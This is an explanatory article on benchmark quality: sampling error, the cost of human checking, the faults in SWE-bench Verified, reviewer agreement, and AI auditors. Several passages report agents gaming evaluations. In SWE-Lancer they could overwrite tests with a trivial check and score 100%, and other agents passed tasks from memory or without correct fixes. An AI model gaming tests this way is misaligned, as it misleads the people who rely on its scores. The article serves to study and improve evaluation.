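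$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share (0.9645), $n$ is the number of tasks inspected (141) and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is 92.0% to 98.5%. An exact binomial calculation, which is closer to what Klie and colleagues recommend, gives 91.9% to 98.8%.

Nobody inspected the other 935 tasks. At the observed rate, about 33 of them have a fault that these annotators would have caught, and the interval allows for roughly 15 to 75. The faulty tasks can't be identified from the sample, so they stay in the benchmark. These figures don't include faults that the annotators overlooked in the 141 tasks they inspected, because a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error.

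The pass rate also differed by type of task. The annotators passed all 49 tasks that require external tools and 47 of the 48 that need none, but only 40 of the 44 hybrid tasks. The confidence interval for the hybrid pass rate is about 79% to 96%, so as many as a fifth of hybrid tasks could be faulty. Even 49 passes out of 49 is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 7%.

Klie and colleagues calculate how precisely a sample estimates the error rate in a set of 1,000 items. If 5% of the items are wrong, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with a sample of 100 and still 2.75 points with a sample of 200. They found few annotation projects that reported an error rate, and none of those that inspected only a subset justified its size.

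These calculations assume that faults are independent, which is doubtful for the benchmark in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It tests an agent's memory with 373 questions about 14 long synthetic records, each a travel-planning conversation or a debate. Four volunteers checked four of the records, with two people on each. They read the whole record and answered its questions blind, and could reply "cannot be answered" if a question was ambiguous. The researchers found 98.25% agreement between these replies and the generated answers.

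A sample of four average-sized records would contain about 96 questions, but questions about the same record depend on the same generated text, so a fault in that text can affect many of them at once. If six of the 14 records were faulty, there would be a 7% chance that four records picked at random included none of the faulty ones.

The researchers drew the four records from the six shortest of the 14. Those six average 23,000 tokens (pieces of words), or perhaps 17,000 English words, while the two longest average 408,000 tokens. The check is good evidence that the method of generating answers works on short records. It gives no direct evidence about the longer ones, which contain more similar hotels, restaurants and arguments, so an ambiguous reference seems more likely.

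### What a usable question costs

Every draft costs something to generate and check, including those that end up in the bin. The cost of a usable question is therefore

$$\text{cost per usable question}=\frac{\text{cost of generating}+\text{number of checks}\times\text{cost per check}}{\text{share kept}}$$

Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question took two hours of annotators' time, including writing, two checks and any repairs. If each draft took that long, the 623 drafts took 1,246 hours. The team kept 75% of them, so each published question took about 2.7 hours (2 ÷ 0.75). At an illustrative rate of $15 an hour, that is $40 per question and almost $19,000 for the benchmark. If the two hours already include time spent on drafts that failed, the cost is $30 per question.

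The checks took up only a small part of this time. On average, annotators took 6.8 minutes to answer an easy question, 10.5 for a mid-level one and 17.7 for a hard one. Weighted by the number of questions at each level, the average is about 10.5 minutes, or 21 minutes for two people. The other hour and 40 minutes must have gone mainly into writing the question, working out the first answer, settling disagreements and fixing errors.

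Generating questions automatically removes most of the writing and can cost very little. AgentSynth, for example, cost $0.60 per recorded run. Suppose a program could write GAIA-like drafts at almost no cost, and two blind answers took 21 minutes per draft. If 68% of the drafts survived, the answers would take 21 ÷ 0.68, or 31 minutes per usable question, which is about $8 at $15 an hour. If only a third survived, they would take 63 minutes, still less than half of what GAIA's questions took. The real figure would be higher, since someone also has to record the answers and resolve the disagreements. But a team that generates its questions can clearly afford to reject many of them, and checking becomes its main expense. Adding a third check, to match SWE-bench Verified's three reviews per task, would then raise the cost by almost half.

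Repairing flawed tasks lets a benchmark keep more of its candidates. The log for *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, records a review of all 5,120 candidate tasks. Of these, 3,642 (71%) needed no change, 693 needed a repair or a rewrite, and 785 were discarded, which left 4,335 (85%). Without repairs, each usable task would cost about 1.4 times as much as generating and reviewing one candidate (1 ÷ 0.71). A repair is worthwhile if repairing and rechecking the task costs less than that.

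Several recent benchmarks checked by experts or students report the checkers' pay or hours. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations in Chinese, paid undergraduates $7 an hour, or $560 in total, to draft 800 consultations. Two experts with master's degrees in law then judged whether each consultation was complete. Each expert worked 15 hours at $15 an hour, so the review cost $450. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of questions about Korean law, paid its legal experts about $75 for revising 20 items and evaluating 60, which the researchers expected to take 2.5 hours.

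*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) has 110 tasks in which web agents gather information and organize it in documents. From the edit histories of finished examples, the researchers estimate that a person needs about three hours per task. At $15 an hour, having one person do each task once would cost $4,950, before any platform fees.

| Benchmark | What a person does | Time per item | Hourly pay | Cost per item |
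|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KoBLEX* | Revise or evaluate a legal question and answer | 2 minutes | $30 | $0.94 |
| *LexPilot* | Judge whether a consultation is complete | 2 minutes (both experts together) | $15 | $0.56 |
| *MRMR* | Validate another annotator's work | 4 minutes | $7 | $0.47 |
| GAIA, easiest level | Answer blind | 7 minutes | $15 (assumed) | $1.70 |
| GAIA, hardest level | Answer blind | 18 minutes | $15 (assumed) | $4.43 |
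| *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | Do the whole task | 3 hours | $15 | $45 |

Answering a question blind takes as long as doing the task, so checking takes more time for longer tasks. Longer tasks also fail the check more often. On GAIA, two blind answers took about 14 minutes in total for an easy question and 35 for a hard one, 2.6 times as long. Only 75% of easy drafts and 47% of hard ones were valid, so the answering time per valid question was about 18 minutes for easy questions and 75 for hard ones, about four times as long. Longer tasks may fail more often because each additional step can introduce a fault. If every step had a 5% chance of a fault, 77% of five-step questions would be sound, but only 46% of fifteen-step questions. GAIA's shares are close to these, but two figures are far too few to show that its faults arise this way.

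Reading alone can take too long to be practical. At 250 words a minute, reading one of the short records that Yang and colleagues' volunteers checked would take a little over an hour, and one of the longest would take about 20 hours. Paul and colleagues' annotators took an average of 5.5 hours to create each task, which would cost $82.50 at $15 an hour. That excludes the time a second annotator then spent working out the answer again.

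Difficult work can also pay more per hour. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) analysed data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. These professionals earned on average 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. Esposito and Zhang conclude that experts who can write and judge the hardest questions are scarce, and that hiring a larger number of people with less expertise can't replace them. The premium is consistent with that view, but the data come from one company and don't show how many more experts would take the work if pay rose further.

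Annotators can check a task faster by following the reference answer than by finding a solution themselves. This saves the most time on long tasks, so teams are more tempted to show annotators the answer as tasks get longer. But long tasks are also the most likely to contain a fault that annotators would find only by attempting the task without the answer.

### When to check only a sample

Checking every question is easiest to justify when faults are common. GAIA's annotators gave 1,246 answers and exposed about 200 faulty drafts, or one for every six answers. Li and colleagues' three annotators made 423 inspections and found five faulty tasks, or one for every 85 inspections. Those tasks had already passed several automatic filters. Inspecting the other 935 tasks would have taken another 2,805 inspections and found perhaps 33 more faulty ones.

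A team could instead spend the money on a larger benchmark. Suppose it can pay for 240 checks and generate questions almost for free. It could publish 120 questions, each checked twice, or 1,000 questions, of which 240 are checked once. For an agent that passes about half the questions, sampling error gives a 95% margin of ±9 percentage points with 120 questions and ±3 points with 1,000. If 4% of the larger set is broken, those questions can shift the score by at most 4 points, so the larger set probably measures the agent better. If 32% is broken, as in GAIA's drafts, the smaller set is clearly better.

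This reasoning doesn't hold near the top of the scale. If an agent fails 5% of the questions and 4% are broken, the broken questions could account for most of its apparent failures. To compare the best agents with people, a team then has to examine individual questions, at least those the agents fail.

The amount of checking needed also depends on the size of the batch. Klie and colleagues note that inspecting every item is often feasible for batches of fewer than 1,000. For larger sets they recommend acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control for deciding whether to accept a batch without estimating its exact error rate. The team chooses an acceptable error rate, a higher one it would not tolerate, and how much risk it will take of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. With error rates of 1% and 3%, a 1% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of accepting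 a bad one, a batch of 1,000 requires a sample of 428. The team accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than eight errors.

Inspectors can often finish much sooner by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, using 3,380 sentences with marked names, of which 6.4% contain an error. With the same thresholds, inspectors would reject the dataset after 92 sentences on average, while estimating its error rate to within one percentage point would take at least 803. The reduction is smaller when the true error rate lies between the two thresholds. For a set of film reviews with 2% errors, the best sequential method still needed 462 items, compared with 682 for a single fixed sample.

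A sample can also show which of the remaining tasks to check first. Four of Li and colleagues' five faulty tasks were hybrids, so it would make sense to start with the 324 remaining hybrid tasks, which likely contain about 29 faults. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot hands, checks new tasks more heavily than established ones. People review at least 20 recorded attempts at each new task and all of its first batch of data. After that, they blindly review about 20% of each batch, plus another 5–10% of the attempts that passed. If even one attempt is marked as a success without evidence that the robot completed the task, the task is suspended until someone repairs it.

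*TerminalWorld* (2026) offers 1,530 terminal tasks and a smaller "Verified" subset that four of the researchers reviewed by hand. Users can choose the full set for variety or the Verified subset for scores they need to trust.

Annotators can also concentrate on suspicious cases. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) left the clear cases to automatic checks and had people review only the rest. This still took 455 hours, some of them from volunteers, and cost about $2,500 in pay. This method finds faults efficiently, but it gives no fair estimate of how many remain, because reviewers never see a random sample of the cases that the automatic checks approved. Klie and colleagues make the same objection to using automatic error detection to estimate quality. Reviewing a small random sample of the approved cases would provide a fair estimate, and it would cost little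 for short items like these.

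## Which errors get past human checkers, and why?

A benchmark can still contain faults after several people have checked every question. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In 2024, three software developers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set. In 2026, engineers re-examined 138 of the tasks for OpenAI and found serious faults in 82.

### Tasks that a program assembled

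The tasks come from SWE-bench, an older benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. A user who finds a fault in a project describes it in a post called an issue. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually new tests. A program pairs the two by searching each pull request's description for references such as "Fixes #18212". The issue's text becomes the agent's instruction, the code from before the fix becomes its environment, and the tests from the pull request become the grader. The agent never sees these tests. It passes if its change makes them succeed and doesn't break other tests that succeeded before.

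Wang, Xu and He (2026) point out in *PAIChecker* that this works only if the issue and the pull request are about exactly the same problem. Developers have no reason to ensure that. They may fix several issues at once or settle details in a discussion that the issue doesn't record, and they write the tests to confirm their own fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who used it. The test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent would fail if it made the setting work, or if it guessed the developers' decision but phrased the warning differently.

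### The review of 2024

To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with the code and had to pass an entry test. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue leaves out too much and on whether the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either point or reported another major problem.

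The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. It chose the 500 from the roughly 539 that remained, first taking as many as possible that would need more than an hour, then filling the rest at random.

Discarding a task on a single complaint is a strict rule, and the review evidently removed many bad tasks. With the best publicly available agent software, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the verified one. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing hard tasks does not fully explain the increase.

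Outsiders had good reason to trust the result. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and applied that rate to other hard tasks. For the remaining tasks, they relied mainly on the three reviews.

### The audit of 2026

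OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults in the tests or the description.

In 49 of them, the tests are too *narrow*, meaning that they require details of the solution that the issue never mentions. In the task pylint-4551, a user wants a diagram tool to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new helper function called "get_annotation", and the test file begins by importing that function by name. An agent can give the user everything they asked for and still fail if its helper has a different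 name, because the import error stops the tests from running.

In another 26 tasks, the tests are too *wide*, meaning they check for things the instruction doesn't ask for. The task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The instruction mentions only one of them, that the function misses a root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

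If nobody could pass the 82 tasks by skill alone, an agent relying on skill could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But agents can also pass a faulty task from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added such a setting around version 4.1. A narrow test can therefore reward a model for having seen the answer during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, although it later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks were broken too, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*.

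### Why 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark

Engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark that OpenAI wants to retire and found 82 of them faulty. That is 59.4% of the audited tasks and at least 16.4% of the benchmark, since they did not examine the other 362. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as the minimum for the whole benchmark.

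The share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably far below 59.4%, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. OpenAI chose them because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct fixes cause such failures. Wang and his co-authors read all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68 of them, or 13.6%. The share was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, but only 5.7% among those that more than 100 agents had solved. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's tests with its instruction. Both models judged the tests too demanding in 117 tasks, or 23%. These included 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks were faulty, SWE-bench Verified would contain about 100 faulty tasks, or 20%.

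These estimates differ partly because the researchers looked for different faults. Wang and colleagues list 30 tasks in which the developers' own fix was incomplete or introduced new bugs, but only one whose tests require exact wording that the issue doesn't give.

Brand and Denain's estimate was too low, mainly because they judged too few of the hard tasks faulty. They rejected 35% of those they inspected. At that rate, OpenAI's 138 tasks would include about 48 faulty ones, or 10% of the benchmark. This comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks are not identical. Still, Brand and Denain meant to be strict and produce an upper bound, so their low estimate suggests that even people looking for faults in suspicious tasks can miss many.

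OpenAI's audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because it started from tasks that a model had failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct repair. Aggarwal and Hu cite a later project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions. False passes raise scores and false failures lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

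### Other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 popular agent benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten of them. The checklist covers, for example, whether the benchmark clears old data between tasks, whether agents can access the reference answers, and whether anyone has shown that a model acting as judge agrees with people. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design. The effect on scores varied widely.

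| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as refusing an impossible request | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
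| WebArena | The judge accepts some empty answers, and the text match ignores irrelevant additions | 1.4–5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and replace them without the password, for instance with a test that checks whether 1 equals 1.

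Blind re-answering would probably not have exposed the first four faults, since annotators who do a task properly don't test whether a bad answer would pass. (Zhu and colleagues chose the ten for their popularity and variety, so seven in ten is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general.)

Question sets without tools or a simulated environment have serious faults too. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 very difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, written by subject experts. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other experts check each question, its reference answer and the explanation of that answer. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, corrected 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain.

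Three quarters of the questions were not necessarily broken, since some corrections affect only the explanation, which is not graded, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound. The changes in models' scores give a better idea of how many were. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on text-only questions whose wording or reference answer changed, and by about 10 points on all text-only questions. Because the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the text-only total (9.95 ÷ 38.04). Most other models' scores give nearly the same share.

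The size of the rise is weaker evidence that the corrections are right, because Zhai and colleagues used models' attempts at the questions to find suspicious ones and suggest repairs. This made them more likely to correct a question when the models disagreed with its reference answer. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

### Why careful reviewers miss faults

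People who write questions or tests often don't notice what they are taking for granted. The pylint developers had just written "get_annotation", so they naturally imported it in the tests. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues' experts changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. The question's writer was thinking of real hardware, and a checker with the same background could read the question many times without seeing a problem.

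Reviewers who approve a task's components one by one can also miss a fault in how they fit together, as in τ-bench. The sympy issue clearly describes a missing root, and the tests are reasonable for the pull request. Reviewers can see the fault only if they notice that the instruction omits two of the three issues. In HLE, too, a question can look fine by itself. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage of checking, over 92% of the problem statements were valid, but only about 60% of the reference answers were.

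In 2024, OpenAI asked its reviewers whether the tests might reject valid solutions, which requires comparing a task's components. This is hard to do well because reviewers have to imagine correct fixes that nobody has written yet. They can easily see that the developers' tests match the developers' fix, but that is also true of tests that are too narrow, which reject other correct fixes because they match that one too closely. Reviewers who didn't know the project would also find it harder to think of other fixes.

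Some faults depend on information outside the task. Wang and colleagues describe a sympy fix that solved the reported problem but made tests fail at random, so the developers had to write another. The benchmark still treats the first fix as correct. A reviewer would have to look through the project's later history to find the fault.

Reviewers may also have information that the agent lacks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study that rechecked the 2024 annotations, describes a task for the plotting library Matplotlib based on an issue about what the parameters "False, 1" do. The issue links to the code but doesn't include it. A reviewer can follow the links and find the issue clear, while an agent without internet access has to guess.

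### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Additional reviewers help a lot if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults, two independent reviewers would both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and three would all miss 2.7% (0.3³).

Now suppose that one fault in five is of a kind that none of the reviewers recognizes, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the others. Each still misses 30% in total, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But three of them together miss

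$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.125^3 = 0.202,$$

or about 20% of all faults, more than seven times as many as before. Further reviewers barely help.

| Number of reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if mistakes are independent | Faults that all of them miss, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 20% |

If all 1,160 tasks that OpenAI discarded in its 2024 SWE-bench review really were faulty, and the three reviewers together missed 2.7% of faulty tasks (30% each, independently), about 30 faulty tasks would have ended up among the final 500. The engineers found 82 in 2026, without looking at 362 of the tasks. The reviewers may have tended to miss the same faulty tasks, or each may have missed more than 30%. Independent reviewers who each missed a little over 40% would have let through about 82, so we can't tell from these totals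 alone which explanation is right.

The recheck in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives more direct evidence that reviewers miss the same errors. Its researchers kept the 981 of 1,699 tasks on which all three reviewers had agreed about whether the tests were adequate. Two of the researchers then looked for tests that the reviewers had called adequate but that require an exact error message the issue doesn't give. They removed 148 tasks, including any they could not agree on. If the reviewers had called the tests adequate in all 148, that is 22% of their unanimous approvals.

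The reviewers caught this fault at least once. In a Django task about retiring a feature, they marked the tests as inadequate for requiring the exact text of a warning. They seem to have applied the standard unevenly, and if some cases are harder to spot than others, different reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

The researchers' main example is also debatable. A Django user complains that certain commands crash with a technical error message instead of showing a readable one. The test requires a particular sentence, ending with the statement that "twelve" is an invalid integer. The researchers count this as a requirement the user never stated. But Python's standard library for parsing commands produces that sentence automatically, so an ordinary fix would probably print it word for word. The two researchers agreed closely on what to remove, but both may have been wrong about this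 example.

Reviewers with different backgrounds or instructions are less likely to miss the same errors than additional reviewers of the same kind. It also helps to give reviewers a reason to suspect a task. In 2024 the developers reviewed randomly chosen tasks, while the 2026 audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing. This difference in selection may have mattered more than the increase from three reviewers to six. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated audit of two benchmarks that people had already reviewed, likewise concludes that several rounds of expert validation may not be enough.

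### What agreement between reviewers can show

Benchmark papers often report how often their reviewers agreed. As with the two *BenchBench* raters, the percentage can be high simply because both call nearly everything sound. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

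Suppose Ann and Ben each review 100 tasks, and each calls 90 sound and 10 broken. They call the same 84 tasks sound and the same 4 broken, so they agree on 88%. By chance they would both say "sound" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "broken" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each had called half the tasks broken and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76.

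Published figures vary just as much. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that search code for faults, a model acting as judge gave the same label as the majority of three people on 556 of 600 items. The labels were fairly evenly split, so chance alone would give only 50.6% agreement, and kappa was 0.85. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers labelled the information in all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether an issue contains a summary, yet kappa was close to zero because almost every issue has one. A low kappa in such a lopsided case means that the agreement gives little evidence that the labels are good, not that they are bad.

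A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because kappa measures only how much the checkers agree. Suppose Ann and Ben check 100 tasks, of which 35 are broken, 20 of them obviously and 15 because the tests require an error message that the task doesn't state. If both flag the 20 and neither thinks about error messages, they agree on every task and kappa is exactly 1, but 15 of the 80 tasks they approve are broken. Detecting those 15 requires evidence from outside the pair, such as a correct solution that the grader rejects.

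Readers often can't judge the checking because papers leave out how people did it. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 language-processing conference papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. Evaluating these texts is different from checking benchmark questions, but it depends on the same choices about annotators, instructions and disagreements. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details about how the evaluation was done, and the median paper reported seven, even though they gave credit for minimal information.

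Of these papers, 23% did not say how many annotators took part, and 15% did not say how many items they judged. Only about half described the guidelines given to annotators. Agreement figures appeared in 46%, and 22% mentioned a procedure for ensuring annotation quality, such as training or a pilot study. None had calculated in advance how many items they needed. When a benchmark paper omits such details, a reader cannot tell whether "three experts verified each question" means that each expert tried to answer it without seeing the answer or only read it quickly.

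Mei and colleagues report that their own annotators matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions about the papers 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51. The sample paragraph they offer as a model for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54 instead.

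## Can AI models do the checking?

Few human reviewers have time to trace every line of a task's reference solution and grader. A language model can do this across a whole benchmark for well under a dollar per task, and three groups published such audits in 2026. Their models found faults that experts had missed, but also raised false alarms and overlooked faults that people saw.

These models judge the task itself. A model acting as grader, such as AgentSynth's verifier, judges what an agent did with the task.

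### How a model audits a task

BenchGuard, the tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment in one prompt. The model first works out from the instruction what an agent has to produce. It then goes through the reference solution line by line to check that it uses the right data and method, and checks that the grader tests what the instruction requires. Next, it looks for information missing from the instruction, ignoring details that an agent could find by opening the files, such as column names. It also checks the environment for problems like missing software. Finally, it merges problems that a single fix would resolve and reports each remaining fault with the relevant lines of code, a severity and a confidence level.

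It helps to read a task's instruction, reference solution and grader together, as two faults in ScienceAgentBench show. The benchmark has 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as biology and geoscience. One instruction specifies the file "ecg_1000hz.csv" for analysis, but the reference solution reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Another calls for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grader checks for names such as "Foscarnet".

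An auditor may also read recorded attempts. If an agent's program does the job but fails because its output is in a different order, the attempt shows that the grader is too strict. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench when it had agents' programs to read, up from 10 without them. On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, the models received only short summaries of the attempts. Two of the five models found more faults with the summaries than without them, two found fewer, and one found the same number.

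### What BenchGuard found

ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed its tasks in several rounds, but BenchGuard still found 12 faults, some of which made a task impossible. The creators confirmed all 12. Nobody knows how many faults BenchGuard missed, and Opus 4.6's score of 10 out of 12 is little help in estimating that number, because those 12 are only the faults BenchGuard found. Correcting the faults changed scores only slightly in the five published comparisons, raising four by 0.3 to 2 points and lowering one by 1.9. Those comparisons used fairly small models, which mostly fail these tasks anyway.

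BIXBench gives a fairer test, because experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks. They revised 17, and BenchGuard's researchers broke the revisions into 24 faults, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous details in the instruction. Five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found 20 of the 24 (83.3%), counting every fault that at least one model found, at a total cost of $14.38. The best model, Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%), and only 11 faults were found by three or more models.

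The researchers used a language model to decide which findings matched the experts' revisions. They checked the exact matches by hand and found none wrong, but two other models used for the same job gave 19 and 17 matches instead of 20. Several of the researchers work for Phylo, which published the revised tasks, though they state that the experts worked independently of the tool.

Combining the findings of five models also combines their false alarms. The models produced 383 findings, of which 272 did not match any expert revision, even partly. The researchers sorted these 272 in under an hour and considered 24 to be strong signs of a fault. The 24 included duplicates and pointed to five tasks in all. One question is about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to fit a zebra finch. In another task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five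 models flagged this, which the experts had missed. The researchers spent about 13 seconds on each finding, so they may well have dismissed some real faults too.

The experts caught an ambiguous phrase, "frequency ratio", that every model missed. They also made at least one needless change, telling agents to give a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader accepts both.

### Auditing 168 benchmarks

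*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit, an auditor that runs on Claude Opus 4.7. It can open files and run commands, so it can handle very different kinds of benchmarks. For each task, it estimates whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given the instruction but not the tests, would produce something the tests accept. Difficulty alone does not count as an issue. An issue is minor if a competent developer could work out what is missing with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would help, for instance because the tests require something the instruction doesn't specify.

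The auditor read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without recorded attempts at them. It reported major issues in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was 13% in mathematics, 14% in coding, 21% in agent and tool-use benchmarks, and about 42% in medicine and safety. Wang and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.60 per task, which would put the whole audit at about $20,000.

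One of the major issues is a wrong reference answer in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The question asks what kind of place an artwork was made for, and the reference answer is "royal palace". The picture shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which he painted for a convent in Florence, so the correct option is "religious institution".

Wang and colleagues tested the auditor by comparing its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with fixes the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently. They also had people review samples of its findings in an internal study. The table gives recall, which is the share of known faults that the auditor found, and precision, which is the share of its findings that were right.

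| Test | Exact match | At least a partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| Precision of 24 findings, judged only by those fixes | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Precision of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks, judged by people | 73% | 91% |
| Precision of 30 minor findings from 12 benchmarks, judged by people | 63% | 83% |
| Precision of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, made with recorded attempts and judged by people | 92% | 96% |

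The 58.3% is a lower bound, because the maintainers did not fix everything. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had left alone. People reviewed the auditor's 11 findings on seven of these tasks and fully confirmed eight of the findings.

### What a rate of 25.7% can support

Someone who knows an auditor's precision and recall can estimate the true share of faulty tasks:

$$\text{true share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

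At 66.7% recall, the true share would be 28% with 73% precision and 22% with 58.3% precision. The false alarms and missed faults roughly cancel, but these figures come from small samples. The 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 83% for the higher precision and 45% to 83% for recall, and combining their extremes gives a true share of 19% to 47%.

The figures also aren't fully comparable. The recall figure comes from one benchmark, an older model and an audit that used recorded attempts. Precision is calculated per finding, while the 25.7% is calculated per task, and flagged tasks have 1.6 major findings on average. People judged findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the auditor may be less accurate on others. In BenchmarkCards, for example, it reported major issues in 197 of 200 tasks. The benchmark may have one fault that affects nearly every task, or the auditor may have repeated the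 same misunderstanding across them.

The audit is still good evidence that serious faults are common. Even if its precision were 58.3% and it missed no faults, about 15% of the audited tasks would be faulty. But the audit can't establish that the share is a quarter rather than a sixth or a third, and someone has to read the finding on a particular task before concluding that the task is faulty.

Rates for single benchmarks are less certain still. The auditor reported major issues in only 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, although OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reported them in 137 of 500 questions (27%), close to the 26% implied by Zhai and colleagues' corrections. Wang and colleagues also audited eight benchmarks with and without recorded attempts. On average, only 53% of the major issues found with attempts were also rated major without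 them. They consider this a substantial overlap, but the audit without attempts missed or underrated almost half of those issues.
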